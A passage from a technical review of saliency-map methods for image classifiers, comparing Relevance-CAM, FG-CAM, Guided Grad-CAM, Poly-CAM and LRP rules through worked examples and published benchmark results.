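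The reason is that the gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over the paths that run only through active neurons. Two inputs have similar gradients if they share many of these paths. Suppose each input activates half the neurons in each layer, and a quarter are active for both. Then half the neurons active for one input are also active for the other, so the share of common paths halves with every layer. After $L$ layers the correlation between the two gradients is $2^{-L}$, or about 0.001 for ten layers. In residual networks with batch normalisation it falls much more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$.

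These proofs cover dense networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the shattering to lessen during training. The proofs also compare gradients for different inputs, whereas a heatmap uses the gradients for one image. Lee and colleagues therefore examined a trained network, using a photograph of a tench (a freshwater fish). At layer 4, the three channels with the largest Grad-CAM weights all highlighted the fish. At layer 3, the Grad-CAM weights were noisy and nearly equal across channels, and even the channel with the largest weight did not highlight the fish. The relevance weights were concentrated on a few channels at both layers, and the top three channels highlighted the fish in each case.

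### From relevance to a heatmap

The method has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps $A_k$ of the chosen layer.
2. At the output, use CLRP's contrastive start: $S_c$ for the chosen class and $-S_c/(N-1)$ for each of the others.
3. Pass the relevance down with the z+ rule until every cell of the chosen layer has a value $R_k(i,j)$.
4. Add up the relevance in each channel to get its weight:
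$$\alpha_k = \sum_{i,j} R_k(i,j).$$
5. Add up the weighted feature maps, $\sum_k \alpha_k A_k(i,j)$, and enlarge the result.

The starting values add up to zero, so if the biases stay out of the z+ rule's denominators, the channel weights do too. In the two-channel example, the classes have weights of $(3,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ and scores of 1, so the starting values are 1 and −1. The z+ rule sends the 1 to the first channel and the −1 to the second. The heatmap is

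$$A_1 - A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ -2 & -4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In a deep network, the convergence of the z+ rule also cancels much of the contrast before relevance reaches the early layers, so the channel weights there are the small differences that remain.

Lee and colleagues give the z+ formula, but *XRelevanceCAM* (You, Ajlouni and colleagues, 2024), which reports using the same propagation settings, describes them as LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. In the example, using LRP-0 in the dense layer would give weights of 4 and −4 and the same heatmap after rescaling, but this isn't guaranteed in larger networks. Eshghi and colleagues consider this dependence on the rules the method's main remaining limitation, because it makes Relevance-CAM harder to apply to a new network than an ordinary gradient method.

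Relevance-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass. In a supplement to their paper, Lee and colleagues report an average of 0.031 seconds per heatmap at the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, against 16.67 seconds for Score-CAM, more than 500 times as long. Score-CAM's running time grows with the number of channels. Layer 2 has 512 channels and the last layer has 2,048, so the gap should be about a quarter as large at layer 2.

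### Tests at different depths

Lee and colleagues ran their main test on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, counting only those that the network classified correctly. They kept the half of the pixels that each heatmap ranked highest and measured the Average Drop in confidence, in per cent:

| Method | ResNet-50, layer 2 | ResNet-50, layer 4 | VGG-16, third pooling layer | VGG-16, last pooling layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
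| Grad-CAM | 74.9 | 23.1 | 85.4 | 23.2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 71.2 | 22.0 | 86.8 | 23.0 |
| Score-CAM | 56.6 | 21.9 | 76.1 | 21.2 |
| Relevance-CAM | 39.0 | 21.5 | 72.3 | 22.4 |

The choice of method hardly matters at the end of the network. At layer 2 of ResNet-50, Relevance-CAM does far better than the others, although its drop is still nearly twice its drop at layer 4. On VGG-16, it leads Score-CAM by only four points at the third pooling layer, and a drop of 72 per cent means that the highlighted half of the picture lacks most of what the classifier needed.

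The localisation results showed a similar pattern. At layer 1 of ResNet-50, the IoU with the object's bounding box was 0.30 for Relevance-CAM, 0.21 for Score-CAM and 0.12 for Grad-CAM. At layer 4, all the methods had an IoU of 0.34.

The advantage over Grad-CAM was 36 points on ResNet-50 and 13 on VGG-16. Residual connections reduce gradient shattering, so the advantage should have been smaller on ResNet-50 if shattered gradients were the whole problem. The comparison is imperfect because 27 convolutional layers lie above layer 2 of ResNet-50, while only six convolutional and three dense layers lie above the third pooling layer of VGG-16. Still, something other than noise in the gradients must be limiting the results on VGG-16.

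The most likely candidate is the single weight given to each channel. Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023) point out in *Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that an early channel responds to both the object and the background, and a single weight can't separate them. They tested several methods at the same pooling layer of VGG-16, again keeping half the pixels but replacing the rest with blurred ones. Average Drop was 72.9 per cent for Grad-CAM, 51.2 for Score-CAM and 27.3 for LayerCAM. LayerCAM uses the same kind of gradients as Grad-CAM but weights each location separately, so the gradients at this layer must still contain much useful information. Some of LayerCAM's lead may come from its noisy heatmaps, which could leave visible pixels scattered over the whole object. Qiu and colleagues did not test Relevance-CAM, and their blurring makes the numbers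 hard to compare with those in the table.

Average Drop is also a doubtful measure. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) tested it on crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes to which they had added geometric shapes. All six classes shared the same backgrounds, so only the shape's pixels could reveal the class, and the researchers knew what a correct heatmap should highlight. They then calculated how well each measure correlated with the actual quality of heatmaps from ten methods, again without Relevance-CAM. Average Drop had the lowest correlation of all the measures, both on these images and on FunnyBirds, another synthetic dataset. Lee and colleagues avoided its worst flaw by fixing the share of pixels at one half, so no heatmap could win by keeping nearly everything. The IoU results also agree with their Average Drop results, which makes an advantage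 at early layers of ResNet-50 fairly credible.

Relevance-CAM also passed a parameter randomisation test. Lee and colleagues randomised ResNet-50 from the output down to layer 1 and judged by eye that the heatmap from layer 2 lost its structure. The informative part of the test is the randomisation of layers above layer 2, which leaves layer 2's feature maps unchanged and can affect the heatmap only through the channel weights. Once layer 2 itself is randomised, its feature maps change too, which would alter the heatmap of almost any CAM method.

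The result may seem surprising, since pixel heatmaps made with z+ hardly changed in the same kind of test. A possible explanation is that the contrastive start removes most of what the classes have in common, and the small remainder can change easily when the weights do.

### Why activation counts twice

Lee and colleagues also object that a gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a channel rather than how much the channel contributed to it. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021), which introduced LIFT-CAM, starts from a similar idea. The feature maps are fixed for a given image and network, so the quality of the heatmap depends on the weights, which should measure the importance of each feature map.

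The trouble is that a contribution already includes the activation, which the heatmap then counts a second time. Take a head with global average pooling and one dense layer, and start LRP-0 from the class score alone. Channel $k$ then has a weight of $w_kF_k$ instead of CAM's $w_k$, and Relevance-CAM gives the same heatmap as Ablation-CAM and LIFT-CAM. For the two-channel example, that is

$$3A_1 - 2A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 12 & -4 \\ -4 & -8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

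Counting activation twice also makes the heatmap depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, so two networks that compute the same function can get different heatmaps. Suppose we double every activation in the first channel and halve its weight in the dense layer. The network's scores and CAM's map stay the same. The channel's contribution is still 3, but Relevance-CAM now multiplies it by activations twice as large, so the top-left cell rises from 12 to 24 while the other cells keep their values.

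In practice, the double count barely changes the scores at the last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM there, without the extra factor, and Relevance-CAM's Average Drop and IoU on ResNet-50 were about the same as Grad-CAM's.

XRelevanceCAM removes the extra factor by dividing each channel's total relevance by its total activation:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\sum_{i,j} R_k(i,j)}{\sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j)}.$$

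This is XGrad-CAM's formula with LRP relevance in place of gradient times activation, so using LRP-0 in the same simple head recovers CAM's map.

You et al. derive the formula from XGrad-CAM's requirements of sensitivity and conservation, but their conservation argument is inconsistent. They describe a penalty of $S_c/(N-1)$ for each of the other classes, then use $S_c/N$ in the derivation. The penalty they describe makes the total relevance zero, which no scaling factor can turn into the class score. The formula is still a reasonable correction for the double count.

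Their experiment is also an outside test of Relevance-CAM. They trained a network to distinguish two kinds of brain tumour in 12,392 microscope images of tissue samples, and compared its heatmaps with structures clinicians had marked. The mean IoU at the network's first layer was 18 per cent for Relevance-CAM and 28.1 per cent for XRelevanceCAM. XRelevanceCAM's advantage averaged about four percentage points across all layers. The test images came from only four patients.

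High overlap in this test also requires a network that uses the marked structures. You et al. caution that a ResNet-50 can classify the images very accurately from context instead, in which case a faithful heatmap should overlap poorly with the marks.

### What the sum over locations discards

By step 3 of the method, LRP has already worked out a separate relevance for every cell of every channel. Step 4 adds these values up and throws away their positions. Take the earlier example of a flattened head with one channel, whose activations and LRP-0 relevances are

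$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The relevances add up to the class score of 6. If we start from the class score alone, as before, Relevance-CAM uses that total as the channel weight and gives

$$6A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 12 \\ 12 & 24 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The total is now 48, so relevance is no longer conserved. The lower-left and upper-right cells have the same value, as in Grad-CAM's map, although the lower-left cell lowered the score. XRelevanceCAM would bring the total back to 6 but leave those two cells equal. Both methods assume that a channel's relevance follows its activation, which is a poor assumption in early layers. If a channel responds to vertical edges on a dog and on the fence behind it, and all its relevance lies on the dog, the heatmap still highlights the fence as much as the dog.

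In their supplement, Lee and colleagues compared Relevance-CAM with contrastive LRP, which keeps the positions. On ResNet-152, Relevance-CAM had an IoU of 0.42 against 0.39 for contrastive LRP at a low threshold, and 0.52 against 0.49 at a high one. On GoogLeNet, it led by 0.01 at the low threshold and 0.04 at the high one. So discarding the positions, as Relevance-CAM does, did not hurt localisation and may have helped slightly. But this is weak evidence about faithfulness, since Grad-CAM also outlined objects better than the more faithful HiResCAM.

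### Do early layers hold information about classes?

Lee and colleagues see an advantage in leaving out the positions. When LRP supplies only one number per channel, the shapes in the heatmap must come from the layer's own feature maps, so the heatmap can show what that layer has learned to detect. For a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, Relevance-CAM separated the two animals even at layer 1 of ResNet-50. Lee and colleagues conclude that early layers extract class-specific information as well as edges and textures.

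The channel weights come from the layers above, so the heatmap for layer 1 may reflect a distinction between the animals that only the later layers make. Lee and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the weights carry no spatial information. If a layer's channels responded only to general features, no choice of weights could produce a heatmap of one class of object. Some feature maps in layer 1 must therefore respond to the zebra and others to the elephant.

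The reply is correct about shapes but doesn't establish that the features are specific to a class. Suppose layer 1 has one channel for stripes and another for smooth grey surfaces. Weights of 1 and −1 could give a heatmap of the zebra alone, even though the first channel would respond just as strongly to a striped deckchair. The later layers only have to determine which textures to add and subtract for this particular photograph, and layer 1 of ResNet-50 has 256 channels to combine. A stricter test would average the weights for "zebra" over many photographs and apply them unchanged to new ones. If the heatmaps then highlighted zebras but not other striped things, the case for class-specific information in layer 1 would be much stronger.

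Lee and colleagues show heatmaps for a picture of a magpie on a bar. The heatmaps from layers 3 and 4 highlight only the bird, the one from layer 2 begins to include the bar, and the one from layer 1 highlights both clearly. Lee and colleagues suggest that early layers treat the bar as part of the magpie class, since magpies in ImageNet often sit on branches. The simpler account seems more likely: the bird and the bar activate some of the same edge channels, and a single weight per channel cannot separate the bird from the bar.

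They also attribute the poor results on VGG-16 to its middle layers being worse at extracting class-specific features. That may be right, and LayerCAM's much better result at the same layer does not contradict it, because LayerCAM adds location information from the layers above. But a poor choice of weights would produce the same low score, so we cannot tell from the score alone what VGG-16 has failed to learn.

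### Other remedies for noisy early layers

Truncating Grad-CAM's gradients can also improve heatmaps from early layers. Before averaging the gradients, Dong and colleagues set the negative ones and the smallest 20 per cent of the positive ones to zero. On PASCAL VOC, adding Grad-CAM's heatmaps from all five stages of VGG-16 gave a mean IoU of 21.6 per cent, compared with 25.3 for the last stage alone. Truncating the gradients raised the five-stage score to 28.3 per cent, still below the 30.8 that LayerCAM reached with five stages. On photographs of defects in industrial surfaces, the truncated version scored 35.4 per cent and LayerCAM 28.9. Dong and colleagues did not test Relevance-CAM, so it is unclear whether LRP's weights would beat this method, which needs less computation.

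Domeniconi and colleagues keep the weights unchanged and use the deeper layers as a filter. Their method, RefineCAM, works with any CAM method. It enlarges the heatmaps from the chosen layer and several deeper ones and multiplies them together, so a pixel stays bright only if it is bright in all of them. They scored the results with ARCC, which combines the effect of altering the highlighted pixels, how small the highlighted area is, and how little the heatmap changes when they recompute it on the masked image. At the shallowest stage of ResNet-18, RefineCAM raised Grad-CAM++'s score from 0.37 to 0.51 and Score-CAM's from 0.37 to 0.54. On Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer, it lowered Grad-CAM++'s score from 0.15 to 0.07.

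Some of these gains may arise because the measure gives higher scores to small highlights. Domeniconi and colleagues also tried the geometric mean, which takes a root of the same product and so ranks the pixels in the same order. For Grad-CAM++, the geometric mean scored 0.57 and the plain product scored 0.63. Since both rank the pixels identically, the product's higher score can only come from making the weaker pixels fainter.

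## Carrying a class activation map down to the pixels

Relevance-CAM takes its channel weights from LRP and then draws an ordinary class activation map. FG-CAM (fine-grained CAM) instead takes channel weights from any CAM method and uses LRP's rules to carry the weighted feature maps from the last convolutional layer down to the pixels. Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023) proposed it in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations* because most CAM methods do badly in early layers.

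Carrying the map down to the pixels also avoids interpolation's assumption that the evidence in a cell comes from the pixels at the same position in the image. *FAME* (2026) examined this assumption in face-recognition networks of different depths. In the deeper networks, cells at the top of the feature map gathered information from the middle of the face. Interpolation would place that evidence too high in the image.

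### Keeping the channels separate

An ordinary class activation map adds up the weighted feature maps. FG-CAM leaves them separate, so each cell of channel $k$ starts with its own value:

$$I_k(i,j) = \alpha_k A_k(i,j).$$

FG-CAM treats these values as relevance. The z+ rule passes them down layer by layer, and the $z^B$ rule handles the last step to the pixels. FG-CAM adds up the channels and sets negative totals to zero only after this propagation ends. The propagation can also stop earlier, for instance at VGG-16's second pooling layer, where the map has 56 by 56 cells. With Grad-CAM's weights, the procedure takes little more computation than LRP.

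Suppose a cell has a value of 3 in one channel and −2 in another. The first channel draws equally on neurons $p$ and $q$ in the layer below, and the second draws equally on $q$ and $r$. Passing the values down separately gives 1.5 to $p$, $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$ to $q$ and −1 to $r$. Adding the channels first would lose these differences.

Qiu and colleagues also offer a version with denoising. They arrange the starting values in a matrix with one row per channel and one column per location, and subtract each row's mean. They then use a singular value decomposition to split the matrix into simple patterns ordered by strength, and keep the strongest tenth, which is about five patterns for VGG-16's 49 locations.

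Subtracting the means changes what the map shows. In the two-channel example with weights $(3,-1)$, the locations' contributions to the class score are 3, 0, 0 and 0 from the first channel and 0, −0.5, −0.5 and −1 from the second. After the subtraction, the second channel's values are 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Its top-left cell now has positive relevance although the channel is inactive there, which never happens in LRP. Each channel also sums to zero, so the map's total is no longer related to the class score. The denoised map shows where each channel contributed more than its own average, so a contribution spread evenly over the picture disappears.

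### Results at the pooling layers

Qiu and colleagues tested FG-CAM on a VGG-16 with batch normalisation, using 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the Average Drop, in per cent, when half the pixels are kept and the rest are blurred.

| Method | Fourth pooling layer | Third pooling layer | Second pooling layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 44.5 | 72.9 | 83.8 |
| FG-Grad-CAM | 18.7 | 19.6 | 19.7 |
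| Score-CAM | 32.6 | 51.2 | 57.1 |
| FG-Score-CAM | 21.1 | 22.6 | 23.5 |
| LayerCAM | 24.3 | 27.3 | 30.8 |

FG-CAM's results hardly depend on the layer, whereas Grad-CAM's map from the second pooling layer is almost useless. At that layer, FG-Grad-CAM also had a higher Average Increase (32.4 per cent) than LayerCAM (24.4) and Grad-CAM (3.3). FG-Grad-CAM did better than LayerCAM on insertion, but LayerCAM did slightly better on deletion, with a smaller area under the curve (0.085 against 0.093).

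The gap between 83.8 and 19.7 overstates the benefit of the descent. Grad-CAM calculates new weights at the second pooling layer, while FG-Grad-CAM still uses those from the end of the network, where Grad-CAM works well. Grad-CAM's last-layer map, enlarged, would be a more informative baseline. Lee and colleagues measured an Average Drop of 23.2 per cent for such a map on an ordinary VGG-16. They used a different version of the network and replaced pixels differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, most of the improvement may come from the choice of layer, and only a few points from carrying the map down.

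To measure localisation, Qiu and colleagues calculated the share of each map's total that fell inside the object's box, using 500 pictures that each had one fairly small object. At the second pooling layer, the share was 30.8 per cent for Grad-CAM, 48.2 per cent for LayerCAM and 50.9 per cent for FG-Grad-CAM. Denoising raised FG-Grad-CAM's share to 65.5 per cent. Subtracting means suppresses evidence spread over the whole picture, so it should raise the share inside the box whether or not the classifier ignored the background.

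### A composite rule in another form

In a network with global average pooling and one dense layer, FG-CAM with CAM's weights starts each cell at $w_kA_k(i,j)$. LRP-0 in the head gives the same cell a relevance of $w_kA_k(i,j)/Z$. The factor $Z$ is the same everywhere, and every later step is linear in the relevance, so the two pixel maps also differ only by $Z$. With Grad-CAM's weights, which are $w_k/Z$, the two maps are identical.

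On such a network, FG-CAM is therefore LRP with LRP-0 in the head, the z+ rule in the convolutional layers and the $z^B$ rule at the image, followed by a ReLU. These are the settings of a composite LRP rule, although Qiu and colleagues present FG-CAM as an alternative to LRP. So FG-CAM has the same weakness as that rule, which is that its fine pattern hardly depends on the class.

The match is only approximate on VGG-16, the network that Qiu and colleagues tested. VGG-16 flattens its last feature maps and passes them through dense layers of 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 neurons, as *Neural network interpretability with layer-wise relevance propagation* (2024) describes. The gradient therefore varies from location to location. LRP-0 uses the gradient at each location, while FG-Grad-CAM uses the channel's average. Conservation tests by Fu and colleagues showed that this difference is not negligible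 on VGG-16.

Qiu and colleagues write that Grad-CAM equals CAM whenever a single dense layer follows the target layer, but this also requires global average pooling. Starting from HiResCAM's products of activation and gradient could restore the exact match on VGG-16, because these products equal LRP-0's relevances in any ReLU head. FG-Score-CAM has no such counterpart because its weights come from masked images.

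### How much the head's rule contributes

Qiu and colleagues compared FG-CAM at the pixel level with ordinary LRP and the contrastive variants CLRP and SGLRP. The third column of numbers is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher is better.

| Method | Average Drop (%) | Average Increase (%) | Insertion minus deletion | Share inside box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
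| LRP | 25.5 | 25.0 | 0.454 | 48.4 |
| CLRP | 30.6 | 24.2 | 0.376 | 59.5 |
| SGLRP | 40.6 | 21.8 | 0.293 | 52.1 |
| FG-Grad-CAM | 16.8 | 36.5 | 0.521 | 49.5 |
| FG-Grad-CAM, denoised | 16.1 | 36.6 | 0.501 | 65.5 |
| FG-Score-CAM | 20.3 | 30.2 | 0.496 | 54.0 |

FG-Grad-CAM clearly beats LRP on the first three measures. But the LRP baseline used the z+ rule in the dense layers too, the same setting in which Gu and colleagues showed that LRP's maps barely depend on the class. Few people who know the composite rule would choose this setting for VGG-16.

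Below the last pooling layer, the baseline and FG-Grad-CAM use the same rules, so the whole gain must come from the head, where the baseline uses z+ and FG-Grad-CAM uses averaged gradients. In the example with neurons $p$, $q$ and $r$, a z+ head would drop the negative channel and give the first channel the class score of 1, so $p$ and $q$ would get 0.5 each. FG-CAM gives $p$ three times as much as $q$, because the evidence against the class also passes through $q$.

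The experiment does not show whether averaging the gradients helps. Testing this would require a third result on the same 2,000 images, from LRP with LRP-0 in the dense layers and everything else unchanged. If its Average Drop were also about 17 per cent, FG-Grad-CAM would have no advantage over composite LRP. A clearly higher figure would suggest that averaging removes noise from VGG-16's gradients, while a lower one would suggest that it discards useful information about location. This test would be easy to run, since software such as Zennit includes ready-made composite rules for LRP.

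In the localisation tests, FG-Grad-CAM put only 1.1 percentage points more of its map inside the box than LRP did. In the ImageNet tests by Kohlbrenner and colleagues, switching from z+ throughout to a composite rule with α = 1 also hardly changed the share inside the box. So FG-Grad-CAM seems to behave much as one would expect of a composite rule on this measure.

The comparison with the contrastive methods has a different problem. If fewer than half of a map's pixels were positive, Qiu and colleagues kept only the positive ones when they calculated Average Drop. CLRP and SGLRP start from values that add up to zero, so their maps probably had fewer positive pixels and kept less of the picture. This rule can't fully explain their poor Average Drop scores, because both also did badly on insertion minus deletion, where it did not apply. Qiu and colleagues suggest that these methods remove important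 parts of the object along with the evidence that other classes share.

Qiu and colleagues think FG-Score-CAM has a larger Average Drop because Grad-CAM's weights are more accurate, an advantage that interpolation normally hides. Another possible explanation is that Score-CAM's weights are all positive, so FG-Score-CAM has no evidence against the class to subtract. Denoising, which introduces negative values, did reduce FG-Score-CAM's Average Drop from 20.3 to 16.8 per cent.

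### Multiplying a coarse map by a fine one

Multiplying two maps is a simpler way to get both class sensitivity and fine detail. Selvaraju and colleagues proposed one such method, Guided Grad-CAM, in the paper that introduced Grad-CAM. It enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the output of Guided Backpropagation. For a picture of a tiger cat and a dog, Grad-CAM marks the region of the cat, and the product also shows the stripes.

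In a test of whether the product distinguishes classes, 43 crowd workers saw maps of photographs with two kinds of object and said which one each map depicted. They were right 61.2 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.4 per cent with Guided Backpropagation alone. Guessing would be right about half the time. The product was barely more faithful than Grad-CAM alone. Its rank correlation with the effect of covering parts of the image was 0.261, against 0.254 for Grad-CAM.

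Adebayo and colleagues then found that Guided Grad-CAM fails the parameter randomisation test. Its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers they randomised, even though Grad-CAM's changed. This is probably because Grad-CAM's map is smooth, so multiplying by it makes the edges in the Guided Backpropagation map brighter or fainter but can't move them or create new ones. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls both guided methods essentially edge detectors.

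*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes how much such failures prove, arguing that the choice of task can confound the comparison between a trained and a random network. It describes custom tasks on which Guided Backpropagation does as well as the plain gradient. This weakens the general case against Guided Backpropagation, but it does not show that Guided Grad-CAM's fine detail on ImageNet photographs comes from what the network has learned.

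Using LRP for the fine map doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), LRP heatmaps of a VGG-16 still showed the structure of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights. CLRP removed much of that structure.

Dhore, Bhat and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Explainable AI*, multiplied Grad-CAM++ by composite LRP. They subtract a threshold chosen by the user from the Grad-CAM++ map and set negative values to zero, so that everything outside the main region vanishes. They then multiply the result by the LRP map and blur the product. These are their results for VGG-16 on ImageNet pictures:

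| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Localisation | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.035 | 0.746 | 0.422 |
| LRP | 0.082 | 0.518 | 0.629 |
| Product | 0.037 | 0.560 | 0.836 |

The faithfulness score is the correlation between the total value of a set of pixels in the map and the change in the network's output when those pixels are replaced. All three scores are low, but the product scores less than half as high as LRP and gains only 0.04 in localisation. The product ranks first only in sparseness, which is almost guaranteed because multiplying by zero removes pixels and multiplying by small values shrinks their values.

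Multiplying two maps also doesn't conserve total relevance. Suppose three pixels have relevances of 2, 2 and 1, summing to a class score of 5, and the enlarged CAM has values of 1, 0.5 and 0 at those pixels. The products are 2, 1 and 0, and their total of 3 has no meaning because rescaling the CAM would change it. FG-CAM, by contrast, divides each cell's value among the neurons below, so the total stays the same apart from what the final ReLU removes.

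Multiplying the maps can also hide an error in either one. If LRP highlights both a zebra and an elephant for the class "zebra", Grad-CAM's map can erase the elephant, and the user won't learn that the fine map was insensitive to the class. An error in the coarse map is worse. If LRP highlighted a source tag, as in the horse pictures that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined, but the coarse map fell below the threshold there, the product would show only the horse. When a cell's evidence comes from pixels elsewhere in the image, as in the face-recognition networks, the product may delete the right pixels and keep the wrong ones.

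CAM and LRP are not independent. With global average pooling and LRP-0 in the head, the relevance that flows down from a cell already adds up to its CAM value divided by $Z$, so multiplying by CAM counts the same evidence twice. If their relevance stays beneath them, two cells with CAM values of 4 and 2 end up with totals in the ratio 4:1 instead of 2:1. This weakens the argument by Dhore and colleagues that the multiplication is a form of cross-verification, in which agreement should increase confidence because the methods work on different principles.

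Other ways of combining the maps are less severe. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) takes the larger of the two values where the maps agree and a soft average where they disagree, so a zero in one map does not necessarily erase the value in the other.

### Combining layers without LRP

One can also build a finer map from the network's intermediate layers. *Zoom-CAM* (Shi, Khademi and colleagues, 2020) makes a map at each of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers, with a separate gradient weight for each location. It then rescales every map to run from 0 to 1, enlarges the coarser ones and takes the largest value at each point.

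Zoom-CAM lowered the top-1 localisation error on ILSVRC to 59.1 per cent, from 62.0 per cent with Grad-CAM. The threshold for drawing boxes was 25 per cent of the maximum for Zoom-CAM and 15 per cent for Grad-CAM. When Shi and colleagues tested the layers one at a time, the last layer localised best. Unlike multiplication, taking the maximum across layers keeps small objects that appear only in an early layer's map, but it also keeps that layer's noise. Rescaling can also make a weak early map as bright as the strongest evidence from the last layer.

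Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *Poly-CAM*, avoid gradients altogether. Their method starts with a class activation map $P_L$ of the last layer and works backwards:

$$P_l = \mathrm{N}\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A_k\Big)\Big)\cdot \mathrm{up}(P_{l+1}).$$

Here, "up" enlarges the coarser map, and $\mathrm{N}$ divides each value of the finer map by the average of its block. Suppose a coarse cell has a value of 6 and the four finer cells beneath it have values of 4, 2, 2 and 0, which average 2. Dividing them by 2 gives 2, 1, 1 and 0, and multiplying these by 6 gives 12, 6, 6 and 0, which average 6 again. Poly-CAM thus preserves the strength of each region, though only roughly because the enlargement is smooth. LRP also distributes a cell's value among finer cells, but it uses the network's connections and can send relevance outside the block.

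The weights $\alpha_k$ come from masking the image. One variant measures confidence when only the region highlighted by a channel is visible, another measures how much confidence falls when that region is hidden, and the third combines the two. The combined variant needs two forward passes per channel, and the five VGG-16 layers it uses have 1,472 channels in total, so one heatmap takes almost 3,000 forward passes. FG-Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and roughly two backward passes.

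On 2,000 ImageNet images, Poly-CAM's combined variant and Zoom-CAM both scored 0.46 on insertion minus deletion with VGG-16, compared with 0.44 for LayerCAM and 0.40 for Grad-CAM. With ResNet-50, Poly-CAM scored 0.39, Zoom-CAM 0.37, and LayerCAM and Grad-CAM both 0.35. Poly-CAM's leads are small for the amount of computation it requires. Qiu and colleagues blurred their images much more heavily, so FG-CAM's scores can't be compared with these.

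Englebert and colleagues think the best way to compare methods is to look at their maps. Poly-CAM does well by this standard, picking out the spots of a spotted salamander where other methods highlight the whole animal. Sharp detail alone is a poor guide to whether a map reflects the model, since Guided Backpropagation's maps are sharp but unreliable, but Poly-CAM did at least pass the randomisation test.

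Among the masking variants, weights based on hiding a region highlight the background more often than weights based on showing it. For example, hiding the mountains behind a barn can lower the network's confidence in "barn", even though the mountains alone would not make it recognise one. Englebert and colleagues conclude that a single heatmap cannot properly represent both kinds of importance.

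## What direct comparisons of the methods have found

Most of the evidence for Relevance-CAM, FG-CAM and Poly-CAM comes from the researchers who proposed them, and uses photographs for which nobody knows what the network relied on. In the most informative comparisons of CAM and LRP, researchers design the images or the network so that they know in advance where a correct heatmap should be bright.

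### Questions about synthetic scenes

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) built such a test in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, using CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with questions about them. Each of their 10,000 pictures shows three to ten solid shapes on a plain grey surface. A simple question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of, concerns a single object, and the heatmap is checked against that object's pixels. The network extracts feature maps with four convolutional layers, combines every pair of locations with the question, and passes the results through dense layers. It answered 98.2 per cent of the simple questions correctly.

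Arras and colleagues used two measures. Mass accuracy is the share of the heatmap's total that lies on the right object. If that object covers N pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the heatmap's N brightest pixels that lie on it. The last column of the table gives the mass that fell on any object rather than the background.

| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|
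| LRP, z+ with $z^B$ at the input | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| LRP, z+ throughout | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Two thirds of Grad-CAM's total fell on the background. Its coarse grid is part of the reason, since Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose to 0.55 for objects of more than 1,000 pixels. The network's design probably explains much of the rest. The convolutional layers never receive the question, so the feature maps are the same for every question about a scene. The network then uses location to pick out the right object, and Grad-CAM loses that information when it averages the gradients. HiResCAM might have done much better, but Arras and colleagues did not test it.

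The mass accuracies somewhat overstate LRP's lead over Grad-CAM. Arras and colleagues tuned every method on the benchmark and tried ten ways of merging the three colour channels into one map. One of these colleagues, Samek, also helped develop LRP. The merging methods that gave the highest mass accuracy squared the values, which concentrates the total in the strongest pixels. For two pixels with values of 3 and 1, squaring changes their shares of the total from 75 and 25 per cent to 90 and 10 per cent. Grad-CAM's map has no colour channels to merge, so it did not benefit from squaring. But LRP also had a very large lead in rank accuracy, which depends only on the order of the pixels. Tuning mattered even more for Integrated Gradients, whose score fell from 0.71 to 0.27 when the baseline was a black image.

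Among the LRP rules compared, the z+ rule in all hidden layers did at least as well as a composite rule with LRP-ε in the last three layers. Using LRP-ε in every dense layer gave worse results, and using it throughout the network gave very poor ones. The z+ result seems to conflict with the finding by Sixt and colleagues that z+ maps barely depend on the class. Arras and colleagues count it as evidence that this weak dependence does little harm in a network of 12 layers.

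However, Sixt and colleagues changed the class being explained without changing any activations, whereas a new question about a CLEVR scene changes the activations in the dense layers. Even a rule that ignored the relevance at the output could therefore highlight a different object when the question changes. The benchmark shows that z+ can find the object a question is about, but it gives little evidence of whether z+ can distinguish the reasons for two competing answers.

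### Evidence for and against

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, ranked the LRP rules almost the other way round. They work in geoscience and tested no CAM methods. They used synthetic pictures of 65 by 65 pixels containing circular and square frames. A network with three convolutional and three dense layers was trained on 450,000 pictures to classify which kind of frame covers more area, and it was right more than 99 per cent of the time. If the answer is "square", pixels in square frames count for it, pixels in circular frames count against it, and blank pixels contribute nothing.

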